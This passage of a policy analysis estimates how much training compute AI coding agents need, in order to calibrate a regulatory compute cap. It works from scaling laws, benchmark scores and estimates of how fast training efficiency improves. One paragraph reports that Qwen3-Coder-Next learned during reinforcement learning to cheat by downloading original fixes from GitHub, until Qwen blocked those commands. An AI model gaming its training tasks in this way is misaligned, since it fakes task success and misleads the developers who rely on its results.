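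This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and test, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. But the points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so larger models had less text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same error in predicting text. They calculated this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula for dividing compute between model size and data. The slope then explained 94.9% of the remaining variation, and g came out at about 0.454.

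Some flattening remained. A curve in which g falls as compute grows fits slightly better than the straight line, with an R-squared of 0.972, and implies that long horizons would take even more compute. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

### What a longer task costs

With A fixed, the horizon is proportional to compute to the power g, so a horizon k times longer needs k^(1/g) times the compute, or about k^2.2. The last column of the table applies this to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour and an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

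| New horizon | Times longer | Times the compute | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 | 4.6 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 4 hours | 4 | 21 | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 8 hours | 8 | 98 | 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 10 hours | 10 | 160 | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP |

By this conversion, moving from a one-hour milestone to an eight-hour working day would raise the cap to more than three times the 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre proposes. The result is sensitive to g because g is in the exponent. If g were 0.35, the eightfold increase in task length would require 380 times the compute, and if it were 0.55, only 44 times.

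### What reliability costs

The same formula can estimate how much more compute a higher success rate requires. Suppose a model completes one-hour tasks half the time. For it to complete them 80% of the time, its 80% horizon must grow to one hour. If extra compute lengthens the 50% and 80% horizons in the same proportion, the amount needed depends only on the ratio between them.

| Basis for the ratio | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | Times the compute |
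|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.1 | 12 |
| Typical of METR's earlier models | 5 | 35 |
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.7 | 185 |

The lowest figure comes from Ord's model, which doesn't describe METR's mixed collection of tasks. The highest is probably inflated by careless failures on short tasks and errors in the human times, which also inflated the similar ratio for Opus 4.6. METR's rough correction for the errors in human times gave ratios of 5 to 6, which imply 35 to 50 times the compute. That is the most reasonable range unless the ratio really widens as models improve, in which case higher reliability would take more compute.

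### What a higher test score costs

Scores on a fixed test usually follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain the shape with an idealised model. Suppose a correct answer takes T tokens and one wrong token spoils it. Let L be the avoidable part of the model's error in predicting text, defined so that the chance of getting one token right is e^(−L). If mistakes are independent, then

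accuracy = e^(−L × T)

According to scaling laws, L falls by the same proportion every time compute grows by the same factor. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving L takes roughly 90 times the compute under Chinchilla scaling. In the formula, halving L turns the accuracy into its own square root, so an invented model that starts at 0.4% would improve like this:

| Compute | Accuracy | Gain in points |
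|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | |
| 90 | 6% | 6 |
| 90^2 | 25% | 19 |
| 90^3 | 50% | 25 |
| 90^4 | 71% | 21 |
| 90^5 | 84% | 13 |

Progress is slow at low scores because almost every answer still contains a mistake, and it slows again at high scores because few mistakes remain.

When accuracy is high, the share of wrong answers is approximately L × T, so halving the error rate also takes about 90 times the compute. Raising a threshold from 60% to 80% halves the error rate, from 40% to 20%, so it takes about two orders of magnitude more compute. The approximation is loose at such low accuracy, and the exact formula gives about 216 times the compute.

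The figure of 90 also depends on exponents that were wrong in the original Chinchilla paper. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart in that paper and refitted the law. The new exponents differed partly because the original fitting program had stopped before finding the best fit. With the corrected exponents, halving L takes about 49 times the compute, and going from 60% to 80% takes about 100 times.

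#### Different tests, different prices

A model's error in predicting text may not be the right starting point. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip that step and fit test accuracy directly to the size of the model and the amount of data. Using 130 training experiments at Apple, they found that the same kind of S-curve fits 12 common tests, but with a different steepness for each. If developers divide compute between model size and data in the best way, the fits imply these costs for going from 60% to 80%:

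| Test | Times the compute |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 10 |
| HumanEval, short programming problems | 140 |
| LBPP, harder programming problems | 530 |

A regulator can't apply one conversion to every test, and nobody has fitted such a curve to SWE-bench Verified or OSWorld using models that share the same methods. The LBPP figure is also a long extrapolation, since all the models in the study scored low on that test. Krajewski and colleagues checked their formula on models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used to fit it, and its predictions were off by two percentage points on average. That is a good result, but it doesn't establish that the formula works for hundredfold increases in compute.

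Faulty questions can make the calculation meaningless for scores near the top of a test. OpenAI's audit implied that an agent that solved only the fair problems would score about 84% on SWE-bench Verified. Krajewski and colleagues suggest adding a maximum score to the formula where one exists. With a maximum of 84% and the original Chinchilla exponents, going from 60% to 80% takes about 280,000 times the compute instead of 216 times, because 80% is then close to the maximum.

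Changing the scaffold can raise a score as much as an enormous increase in compute would. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold. The best public scaffold known to use the model scored 62.2%. The Chinchilla-based formula equates that difference to about 250 times the compute. Some of the gap may come from different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the versions' training compute did not differ by anything close to a factor of 250.

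#### Two prices for doubling the horizon

The idealised model can also price a longer horizon, and the answer is very different from the one that Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity gives. Fogelson and colleagues cite a theory in which a task consists of n independent steps, each with a small error rate ε. The longest task that an agent completes with probability q then has

n ≈ −ln(q) ÷ ε

steps. Doubling the horizon therefore means halving ε. If the error rate per step falls as slowly as L does, this takes 90 times the compute, compared with 4.6 times by the elasticity.

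The lower estimate of the extra compute is better supported because it comes from measured or inferred horizons. The higher estimate assumes that a single mistake ruins the task, but an agent can run its code, detect the failure and try again. It also assumes that errors in the steps that matter become rarer as slowly as errors in predicting text, while the GSM8K result suggests that they can fall much faster.

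### What happened between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

These conversions fit poorly with estimates for real models. METR estimates a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 17-fold increase. At an elasticity of 0.454, that increase should have taken about 520 times the training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose only about 1.6 times, from 2.1 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

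Errors in the estimates can't easily explain a gap that large. If GPT-4's horizon was at the top of METR's interval and Claude's was at the bottom, the horizon grew only 4.6 times, which the formula says would take 29 times the compute. If GPT-4 also took a third of the estimated compute and Claude was at the top of Epoch's range, 10^26 FLOP, compute grew 14 times. Even under these assumptions, which all favour the formula, it implies twice as much compute as Anthropic would have used.

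Test scores support the same conclusion. GPT-4o scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 70%. The formula based on Chinchilla's original exponents implies that this rise needs about 1,600 times the compute, and the corrected exponents imply about 600 times. But Epoch estimates that Claude was trained with slightly less compute than GPT-4o. The two scores came from different scaffolds, which explains part of the rise but hardly all of it.

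Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the amount of compute. Whitfill and colleagues use their equation to estimate how quickly training methods improved. They divide the growth rate of the horizon by g to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtract the growth rate of actual training compute. They estimate that methods became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37 times.

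If efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year, methods would have become about 11 or 12 times as efficient in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To explain the whole gap, efficiency would have had to improve about 19-fold a year. That rate is within the interval but far above the central estimate, so progress in this period was probably unusually fast, or the elasticity is too low for newer models.

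Post-training is a likely cause of both. The Llama and Qwen models used to estimate the elasticity had no reasoning training, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length before answering. Epoch AI attributes a tenfold saving in pre-training compute to reasoning techniques, which shows that one change in method can replace a great deal of compute. That saving can't simply be multiplied by the 3.5-fold annual improvement, which already includes some post-training.

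Better data can have an even larger effect. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of general web text, using from 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Despite this 6,000-fold range in compute, those models did no better than chance on the programming and mathematics tests. Models trained on a mixture that included code and mathematics improved steadily as compute increased. If a skill is missing from the training data, more compute may not help at all, but adding the right data can raise scores without more compute. This may also be why agents improved so quickly once developers began to train them on agents' tasks.

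Pimpale and colleagues found further evidence that compute alone predicts progress poorly. They used earlier models to predict the scores of the best later models on six question-and-answer tests. A model's release date predicted its scores better than its training compute did in two of the three methods they compared, and slightly worse in the third. They suggest that the date works well because it reflects improvements in methods as well as growth in compute.

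### Which way the conversion can be used

The conversion is a poor guide for raising a cap. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP for an eight-hour horizon. A year after that model came out, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours. Its compute is unknown, but the rough outside guess for the later Claude Mythos is only about 10^27 FLOP. A regulator who had set a cap at 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP to prevent agents with an eight-hour horizon would probably not have prevented any of them. The figure is best read as the compute a developer would need if it learned nothing new about training.

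The conversion is more defensible for lowering a cap, because the regulator can ask what today's methods would produce with less compute. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 1/34 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated compute. With g at 0.454, a model trained to that limit with the same methods would have a horizon of about 12 minutes. The calculation stays within the range of compute that Whitfill and colleagues studied, since Llama 3.1-405B used slightly more training compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it applies an elasticity estimated from models without reasoning training to a model that had it, and it ignores distillation from larger models.

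### Bounded and unbounded measures

A cap that holds a model to a 12-minute horizon will eventually stop doing so, because methods keep improving. How much this matters depends on the kind of ability the cap is meant to limit. Fogelson and colleagues distinguish between bounded measures, which have a maximum, and unbounded measures, which don't. They compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right, a share that can't exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to complete ever longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, and the length of those tasks has no maximum.

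They prove that on any bounded measure, the gap between a developer with a fixed budget and one with an exponentially growing budget eventually shrinks to nothing, provided both benefit from the same improvements in methods and hardware. Both approach the maximum, but the developer with the growing budget does so sooner. On most unbounded measures of practical interest, including the time horizon, the gap never closes. The exceptions are measures that grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

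The same skill can have both a bounded and an unbounded measure. Chess programs can keep getting stronger against one another as compute grows, but their win rate against people can't exceed 100%, and a program running on a cheap phone can already beat a world champion.

This distinction affects what a compute cap can achieve. If the danger begins at a fixed level, such as reliably completing hour-long tasks, developers under the cap will eventually reach that level through better methods. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that export controls on chips act as a delay rather than a permanent ceiling when the ability is bounded. If the danger comes from having a longer horizon than everyone else, a cap can permanently keep the developers it binds behind those it doesn't. Their own horizons would still grow, though, so the cap couldn't hold this unbounded measure at a chosen value.

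Cheaper chips let a developer with a fixed budget buy more computation, but they don't raise the number of operations that a cap on FLOP allows. Progress under the cap can come only from better methods. If methods improve by a factor of 3.5 a year, models trained with 10^24 FLOP would take about 2.8 years to go from a 12-minute horizon to one hour, or between one and five years at the ends of Whitfill and colleagues' interval.

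The cap might also slow the improvement in methods, but probably not by much if it applies only to individual training runs. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, larger training runs and better methods both lengthen the horizon, and better methods come from experiments. They cite an estimate for OpenAI in which a 1% increase in research input makes methods about 0.95% more efficient. If training compute stopped growing but research continued to expand at the same rate, a little under half of the growth in the horizon would remain. If the cap also limited experiments, growth would slow further. Their model would not apply if AI systems could speed up research without more compute, a possibility they explicitly exclude.

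On these estimates, a regulator would have to lower the cap by a factor of about 3.5 every year to keep new models at the same horizon.

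## The milestones side by side in FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that the first models to reach the early milestones were trained with 3.4 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a range far too narrow to be meaningful. A regulator who bases a cap on these models will therefore arrive at about the same number whether the milestone is a coding score of 33%, a coding score of 70%, or a one-hour time horizon. The cap depends much more on whether the regulator uses the first model to reach a milestone or the one that reached it with the least compute. By early 2026, small models had reached the same coding scores with roughly a hundredth of the training compute.

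### How little compute a coding agent takes

The lowest-compute crossings come from open-weight models, because outsiders can often calculate their compute as 6 × active parameters × tokens. Alibaba Cloud says the Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. Poolside, which makes coding models, reports 30 trillion for its Laguna XS.2. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes two small Qwen3 models with extra training in software repair.

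The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified. The independent scores come from Vals AI, except DeepSeek-R1's, which comes from Epoch AI. "Assumed" marks a token count borrowed from Qwen's models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Developers' score | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 27 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 6 × 10^24 | | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 billion | | 5 × 10^24 | 62.4% | 33.6% |
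| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32 billion | 15 to 36 trillion (assumed) | 3 to 7 × 10^24 | 71.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 37 billion | | 4 × 10^24 | 57.6% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 3 × 10^24 | | 88.8% |
| SWE-TRACE-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | 38.9% | |
| SWE-TRACE-30B | 3 billion | 36 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 63.5% | |
| Laguna XS.2 | 3 billion | 30 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | | 55.2% |
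| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3 billion | 15 trillion, then "trillions" more | 3 to 6 × 10^23 | 71% | |

The FLOP figures for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 come from MIRI. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 3 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 6 × 10^24 with 8-bit ones, so MIRI's figure for that model is plausible.

Qwen3-Coder-Next matters most because it scored above 70% with the least compute. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. It then trained the model on trillions more tokens of code and agents' work, at 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP per trillion. Ten trillion of these extra tokens would bring the total to only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds an unknown amount.

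The upper end of the range comes from Alibaba Cloud's statement that the base model used 9.3% as much compute as Qwen3-32B, which implies about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That comparison is probably of chip time rather than operations. Alibaba Cloud also says that the base model took a little under 80% of the chip hours of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but by the formula it needed only 42% as many operations. The true count is therefore probably nearer the low end.

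Qwen got this performance from a small model largely by giving it many coding tasks to practice on. Qwen (2026) describes about 800,000 repair tasks in more than nine programming languages, made by putting faults into working code and keeping only the faults that made a test fail. During reinforcement learning, the model's average attempt grew from 50 steps to 130. The model also learned to cheat by downloading the original fix from GitHub. Qwen blocked commands that combined a link to a project with a tool for fetching it, and found no more cheating in the sample of runs it then read.

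Small models could not do this a generation earlier. *ANTE* (2026) reports a score of 48.6% for Kimi-Dev-72B and no more than 18% for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the same comparison. Kimi-Dev-72B is based on Qwen 2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train according to Epoch AI, at least 13 times as much as Qwen3-Coder-Next.

Part of the saving in compute comes from using only a small fraction of a model's parameters for each token. By contrast, *Pairing Matters* (2026) describes Mistral's Devstral Small as a model that uses all 24 billion of its parameters. Training it would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP after about seven trillion tokens.

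#### What the small models' scores are worth

Developers' own scores can be far above independent ones. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI published 62.4%, Vals AI measured 33.6%, and *SWE-TRACE* reports 26.0% with the same scaffold as Vals AI. Differences in how much the model reasoned probably explain much of the gap. Vals AI uses each provider's default settings, and on SWE-rebench, a test that draws new repair tasks from GitHub every month, asking this model to reason harder nearly doubled its success rate. The same training run can therefore fall short of a 33% milestone or pass a 50% one, depending on settings that a cap on training compute can't control.

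Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a smaller gap. VentureBeat's *Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking emerges as leading open source AI* reported that the model beat GPT-5 on several tests, but under Vals AI's conditions it scored nine points below GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified.

Vals AI has not published a score for Qwen3-Coder-Next, but SWE-rebench has tested it on tasks too recent for the model to have memorised. It scored 40.0% on the January 2026 tasks, compared with 51.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 (AI-Radar, 2026), and 54.4% on the February tasks, compared with 65.3% (AI-Radar, *SWE-rebench*). Each month had only about 50 tasks, so a score could easily be off by seven points, but the small model was 11 or 12 points behind both times, compared with about seven on SWE-bench Verified. The gap was wider in Qwen's own tests of command-line work, where the small model's best score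 was 36.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58.4%. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a real agent, but its 71% on SWE-bench Verified probably overstates how close it is to the leading models.

Independent results are strong enough to confirm the lower two coding milestones, 50% and 70%. Laguna XS.2 passed 50% in Vals AI's tests with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That could be an overestimate, since Poolside gives only 15 trillion tokens for the model's successor, Laguna XS 2.1. Among the independently tested models in the table that passed 70%, DeepSeek V4 Flash used the least training compute, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate depends on an assumed token count and on the tested version being the same size as the original. Models released this late may also have memorised some of the answers.

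#### Counting the teacher

The low FLOP count for Qwen3-Coder-Next leaves out the contribution of a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, which has 35 billion active parameters. Qwen used the larger model to clean up web pages, write questions and answers, and produce examples of an agent at work. Qwen also trained several specialist versions of the small model and distilled them into the final one.

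Training a teacher of that size takes 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. After 1.3 trillion tokens, it would have used as much compute as the small model's entire first stage of training. If Qwen trained it on ten trillion tokens, the teacher and student together took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a thirteenth of the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more than twice MIRI's limit.

### The comparison

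The table combines these results with the first crossings. Empty cells mean no usable estimate exists. Epoch AI labels all the FLOP estimates for first crossings "low-precision", and the coding scores for Qwen3-Coder-Next come from its developer.

| Milestone | First crossing | Date | FLOP | Lowest-compute crossing | FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score of 33% | GPT-4o | August 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3 to 6 × 10^23 | 60 to 130 |
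| Coding score of 50% | Probably the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October to December 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3 to 6 × 10^23 | 60 to 120 |
| Coding score of 70% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3 to 6 × 10^23 | 60 to 110 |
| Human-level OSWorld, one attempt | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | | Holo3-35B-A3B | Probably below 10^24 | |
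| 50% horizon of one hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 3 to 7 × 10^24 | 5 to 11 |
| 50% horizon of one working day | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | | | |
| Measured benefit at work | No single model | Early 2025 to April 2026 | | | | |
| Agents in one in five established projects | No single model | October 2025 to January 2026 | | | | |

Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly qualifies for the one-hour row. METR has measured it only on the original tasks, where its horizon was 58 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 56 minutes on those tasks, so a regulator who counts one has to count the other. On the same tasks, gpt-oss-120b fell short, with 45 minutes. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that Moonshot's announcement discussed only post-training, so the table's compute figure for Kimi K2 Thinking is based on an assumed token count.

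The ratio for the one-hour horizon is probably lower than the ratio for coding because METR has measured few small models. According to *louismegatron's shortform*, METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 earlier models on the newer tasks, and none of those 14 was Chinese. If METR tested models like Qwen3-Coder-Next, the lowest compute figure for the one-hour horizon might fall much further.

louismegatron also argues that cheap models can match expensive ones through repetition. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a model that passes 30% of tasks would pass 51% with two attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but GPT-5 failed some two-hour tasks every time. The user also needs a way to tell which attempt worked. Where software has good tests, though, repetition lets a developer make up for a small training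 run with computation that the cap doesn't count.

### What moves the figure

Four of the milestones have a compute estimate for the first model to reach them, and these estimates differ by at most a factor of 1.1. The range widens to about a factor of four if agents first gave a measurable benefit with Claude Opus 4, whose compute estimate is speculative. The milestones without estimates may have taken more compute. If Claude Opus 4.6 took 10^27 FLOP, the outside guess for Claude Mythos, choosing the working-day horizon as the milestone would raise the figure about 30-fold. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude Opus 4.6 took close to that much.

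Published estimates of models' training compute do not support the claim that a harder milestone raises the calibration point by orders of magnitude. The claim holds only if methods stay fixed, but developers reached the harder milestones mainly by improving their methods.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model to reach 70% on the coding benchmark, took about 60 to 130 times as much training compute as Qwen3-Coder-Next, the lowest-compute model to do so. Better methods and data probably again account for most of the gap, since about a year passed between the two models. The gap is also wider because Anthropic had no reason to look for the smallest run that would reach 70%, and because it leaves out the compute used to train Qwen3-Coder-Next's teacher model. Including that compute cuts the ratio to about 13.

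Most of the spread in training compute therefore comes from changes in training methods. For calibrating a limit, the date matters more than the choice of milestone, because the compute used to reach a 70% coding score fell more in one year than the estimates for the first models to reach each milestone differ from one another.

### How a figure ages

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. MIRI cites Ho and colleagues (2024) for a factor of about 3 a year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a factor of about 6 a year. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, also in December 2025, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

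The table applies these rates to the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2025. The last column gives the time until a developer could match that model with 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit.

| Yearly reduction in compute | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.2 years |
| 6 times | 5.7 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^23 | 2 years |
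| 16 times | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 5.7 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^21 | 10 months |

After two years, the highest projection is 400 times the lowest. That gap is far larger than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of Claude's compute, so a regulator would gain little from a more precise starting figure without a better estimate of the rate.

As a rough check, Qwen3-Coder-Next reached a coding score similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about a year later, using 3 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That matches or slightly beats the 60-fold rate. Including its teacher brings the total to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 16-fold rate. Neither count fits a 3-fold rate. One model and one test can't establish the true rate, though, particularly since Claude's score predates practice tasks that resemble the test so closely.

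A cap has to stop the route to an agent that takes the least compute, whether that route uses distillation, synthetic tasks or anything else that works. The faster rates are therefore more relevant than a rate for training from scratch, but projecting them far ahead is risky. At 60 times a year, a model with 3 billion active parameters would need only about half a trillion tokens by February 2027 to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody has shown anything close to that, and at some point a small run will not have enough text to teach the model what it must know.

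### Turning a milestone into a cap

#### Use the lowest figure

A regulator determined to prevent new coding agents could set the cap below 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the lowest figure in the comparison. Any higher cap would allow training runs as small as some that have already produced coding agents. But a cap this low would also ban many models that are not agentic. GPT-4 took 70 times as much compute, and even DeepSeek-V2, an efficient chat model from 2024, took about three times as much. New translation, tutoring or medical models trained with that much compute would be illegal unless the law made exceptions. MIRI's draft treaty invites such exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

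A cap this low would be difficult to enforce and would need a much stricter register of chips. The largest cluster that could go unregistered under MIRI's treaty would reach 3 × 10^23 FLOP in about seven months. At MIRI's estimated price per operation, the run would cost around $300,000, which many small companies could afford.

The lowest figure would also be out of date before the law took effect. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote the proposal. If compute requirements fell 6-fold a year, the compute needed would drop from 3 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^21 FLOP in two years, below the level at which MIRI would monitor training.

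#### Take the first crossing and subtract a margin

A less strict rule takes the training compute of the first model to reach the milestone and divides it by a safety margin. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about a factor of ten to allow for future enhancements, which would turn the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet into a cap of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers could still train models with a little less compute than gpt-oss-120b, so this cap would do less harm to ordinary tools.

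The margin only lasts for a limited time, though. If the compute needed to reach the milestone falls by a factor of r each year, a margin of r^t keeps the milestone out of reach for t years. A tenfold margin lasts a little over two years if r is 3, 15 months if r is 6, ten months if r is 16 and seven months if r is 60. Starting from February 2025, that margin would have run out by mid-2026 at all but the slowest of these rates. Qwen3-Coder-Next is evidence that it has run out, because the model used about a tenth of the compute that this cap allows.

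#### Set a range and revise it

The two figures could also mark the ends of a range in which training runs need approval. Developers could train freely below about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and runs above about 3 × 10^25 would be prohibited. The regulator would approve a run within the range on condition that testers check the finished model for agentic competence before anyone else uses it.

MIRI's objection that testing a finished model may come too late is strong when the danger is superintelligence. It is much weaker when the milestone is a model that can repair half the faults in a set of Python projects, because a developer can test such a model on its own computers for a week without much risk. The range therefore suits a tool-only regime better than it suits MIRI's purpose. It also lets the regulator distinguish a translation model from a coding agent of the same size, which the regulator could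 not do with a single number.

The range still needs revision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly and adjust it when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. The paper rejects capability tests as the limit itself, because they can miss unknown dangers, but considers a broad set of them good enough for calibrating it, with a substantial safety margin. It doesn't specify which tests to use. The coding milestones are obvious candidates, but SWE-bench Verified has become too easy and too contaminated to be useful for much longer.

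The law has to let regulators act quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the threshold without a full vote of Parliament. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act has no formula for doing so, and that one group of experts wants to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Because the EU wants to pick out the largest models, which keep growing, its threshold may have to rise, while a cap tied to a fixed ability has to fall. A legislature that copied the EU's review procedure could easily revise a cap in the wrong direction.

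If the range is revised only after a model crosses the milestone, that model will already exist, and nobody can recall it if its developer has published the parameters. A schedule that lowers both ends of the range automatically, by perhaps a factor of six a year, would avoid this. The experts could slow the schedule if small models improved less than expected. Six lies between the rates in dispute, and a regulator more worried about agents than about lost tools would choose a higher number.

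#### Which mistake costs more

If the cap is too low, people lose tools they would have valued until someone raises it. If it is too high, agents spread and may be impossible to withdraw. The second mistake is harder to reverse, which favours starting with a low cap, but how strongly depends on what the agents can do. A useful coding agent with a one-hour horizon is far from an uncontrollable system, and a few more would add little danger when many already exist.

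The number of models that already exist also weakens the case for strictness. MIRI's treaty would allow 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. For a model with 3 billion active parameters, that is enough for more than five trillion tokens, which might cover all the specialised training that turned Qwen's base model into Qwen3-Coder-Next. A cap on new runs can therefore be very strict without producing a tool-only regime, unless the limit on post-training is also much lower. MIRI can accept this because its aim is to prevent superintelligence. It mentions that someone worried about job losses might want limits so low that nobody could train anything better than existing models, but it doesn't take that position.

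### Whether any number can hold

Critics of compute thresholds doubt that any fixed number will work. MIRI cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) for several of their reasons: the link between compute and risk is uncertain, post-training and longer thinking can add ability with little or no extra training compute, and nobody has fully settled which operations to count. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who support a cap, also expect new techniques to soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

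A cap of 10^25 FLOP set in early 2025 would have been lower than the training compute of every model in the comparison that was first to reach a milestone and for which there is an estimate. A year later, the same cap would have stopped none of the small models that reached the same scores. Ansari adds that the EU and the United States relied on developers to report their own compute and had no independent way to detect a training run disguised through distillation or divided among several sites.

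Regularly revising the cap answers the objection that it is fixed, but only while it stays high enough to enforce. With each reduction, the law covers smaller clusters and cheaper runs. MIRI points out that 100,000 chips on a 10^26 FLOP run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 FLOP run. At the faster rates, a regulator would be looking for runs that fit in a single office within two or three years.

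MIRI proposes an agreement that would slow the change in methods by restricting AI research. Inspectors would probably check training runs above 10^22 FLOP against a list of permitted algorithms, all of which existed before the agreement. MIRI argues that compute would then be a more reliable indicator of ability. If research limits slowed the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given ability from 16 times to 3, a tenfold margin would last two years instead of ten months.

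Qwen's results suggest that this would be hardest to enforce for training data. Much of the improvement came from 800,000 practice tasks, and it is unclear whether a list of permitted algorithms would forbid someone from making more of them. MIRI claims only that its agreement would limit improvements in data "to some extent". It also admits it is gambling that illicit research would not achieve too much, and warns that research limits would become harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research were widely available.

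Even a perfect freeze on research would leave developers with the methods that existed when it began, including those behind Qwen3-Coder-Next. The estimates for the first crossings reflect methods from 2024 and early 2025, and a developer working under a freeze in late 2026 would have better ones. A regulator who relied on research limits would therefore have to start from the crossing that used the least compute.
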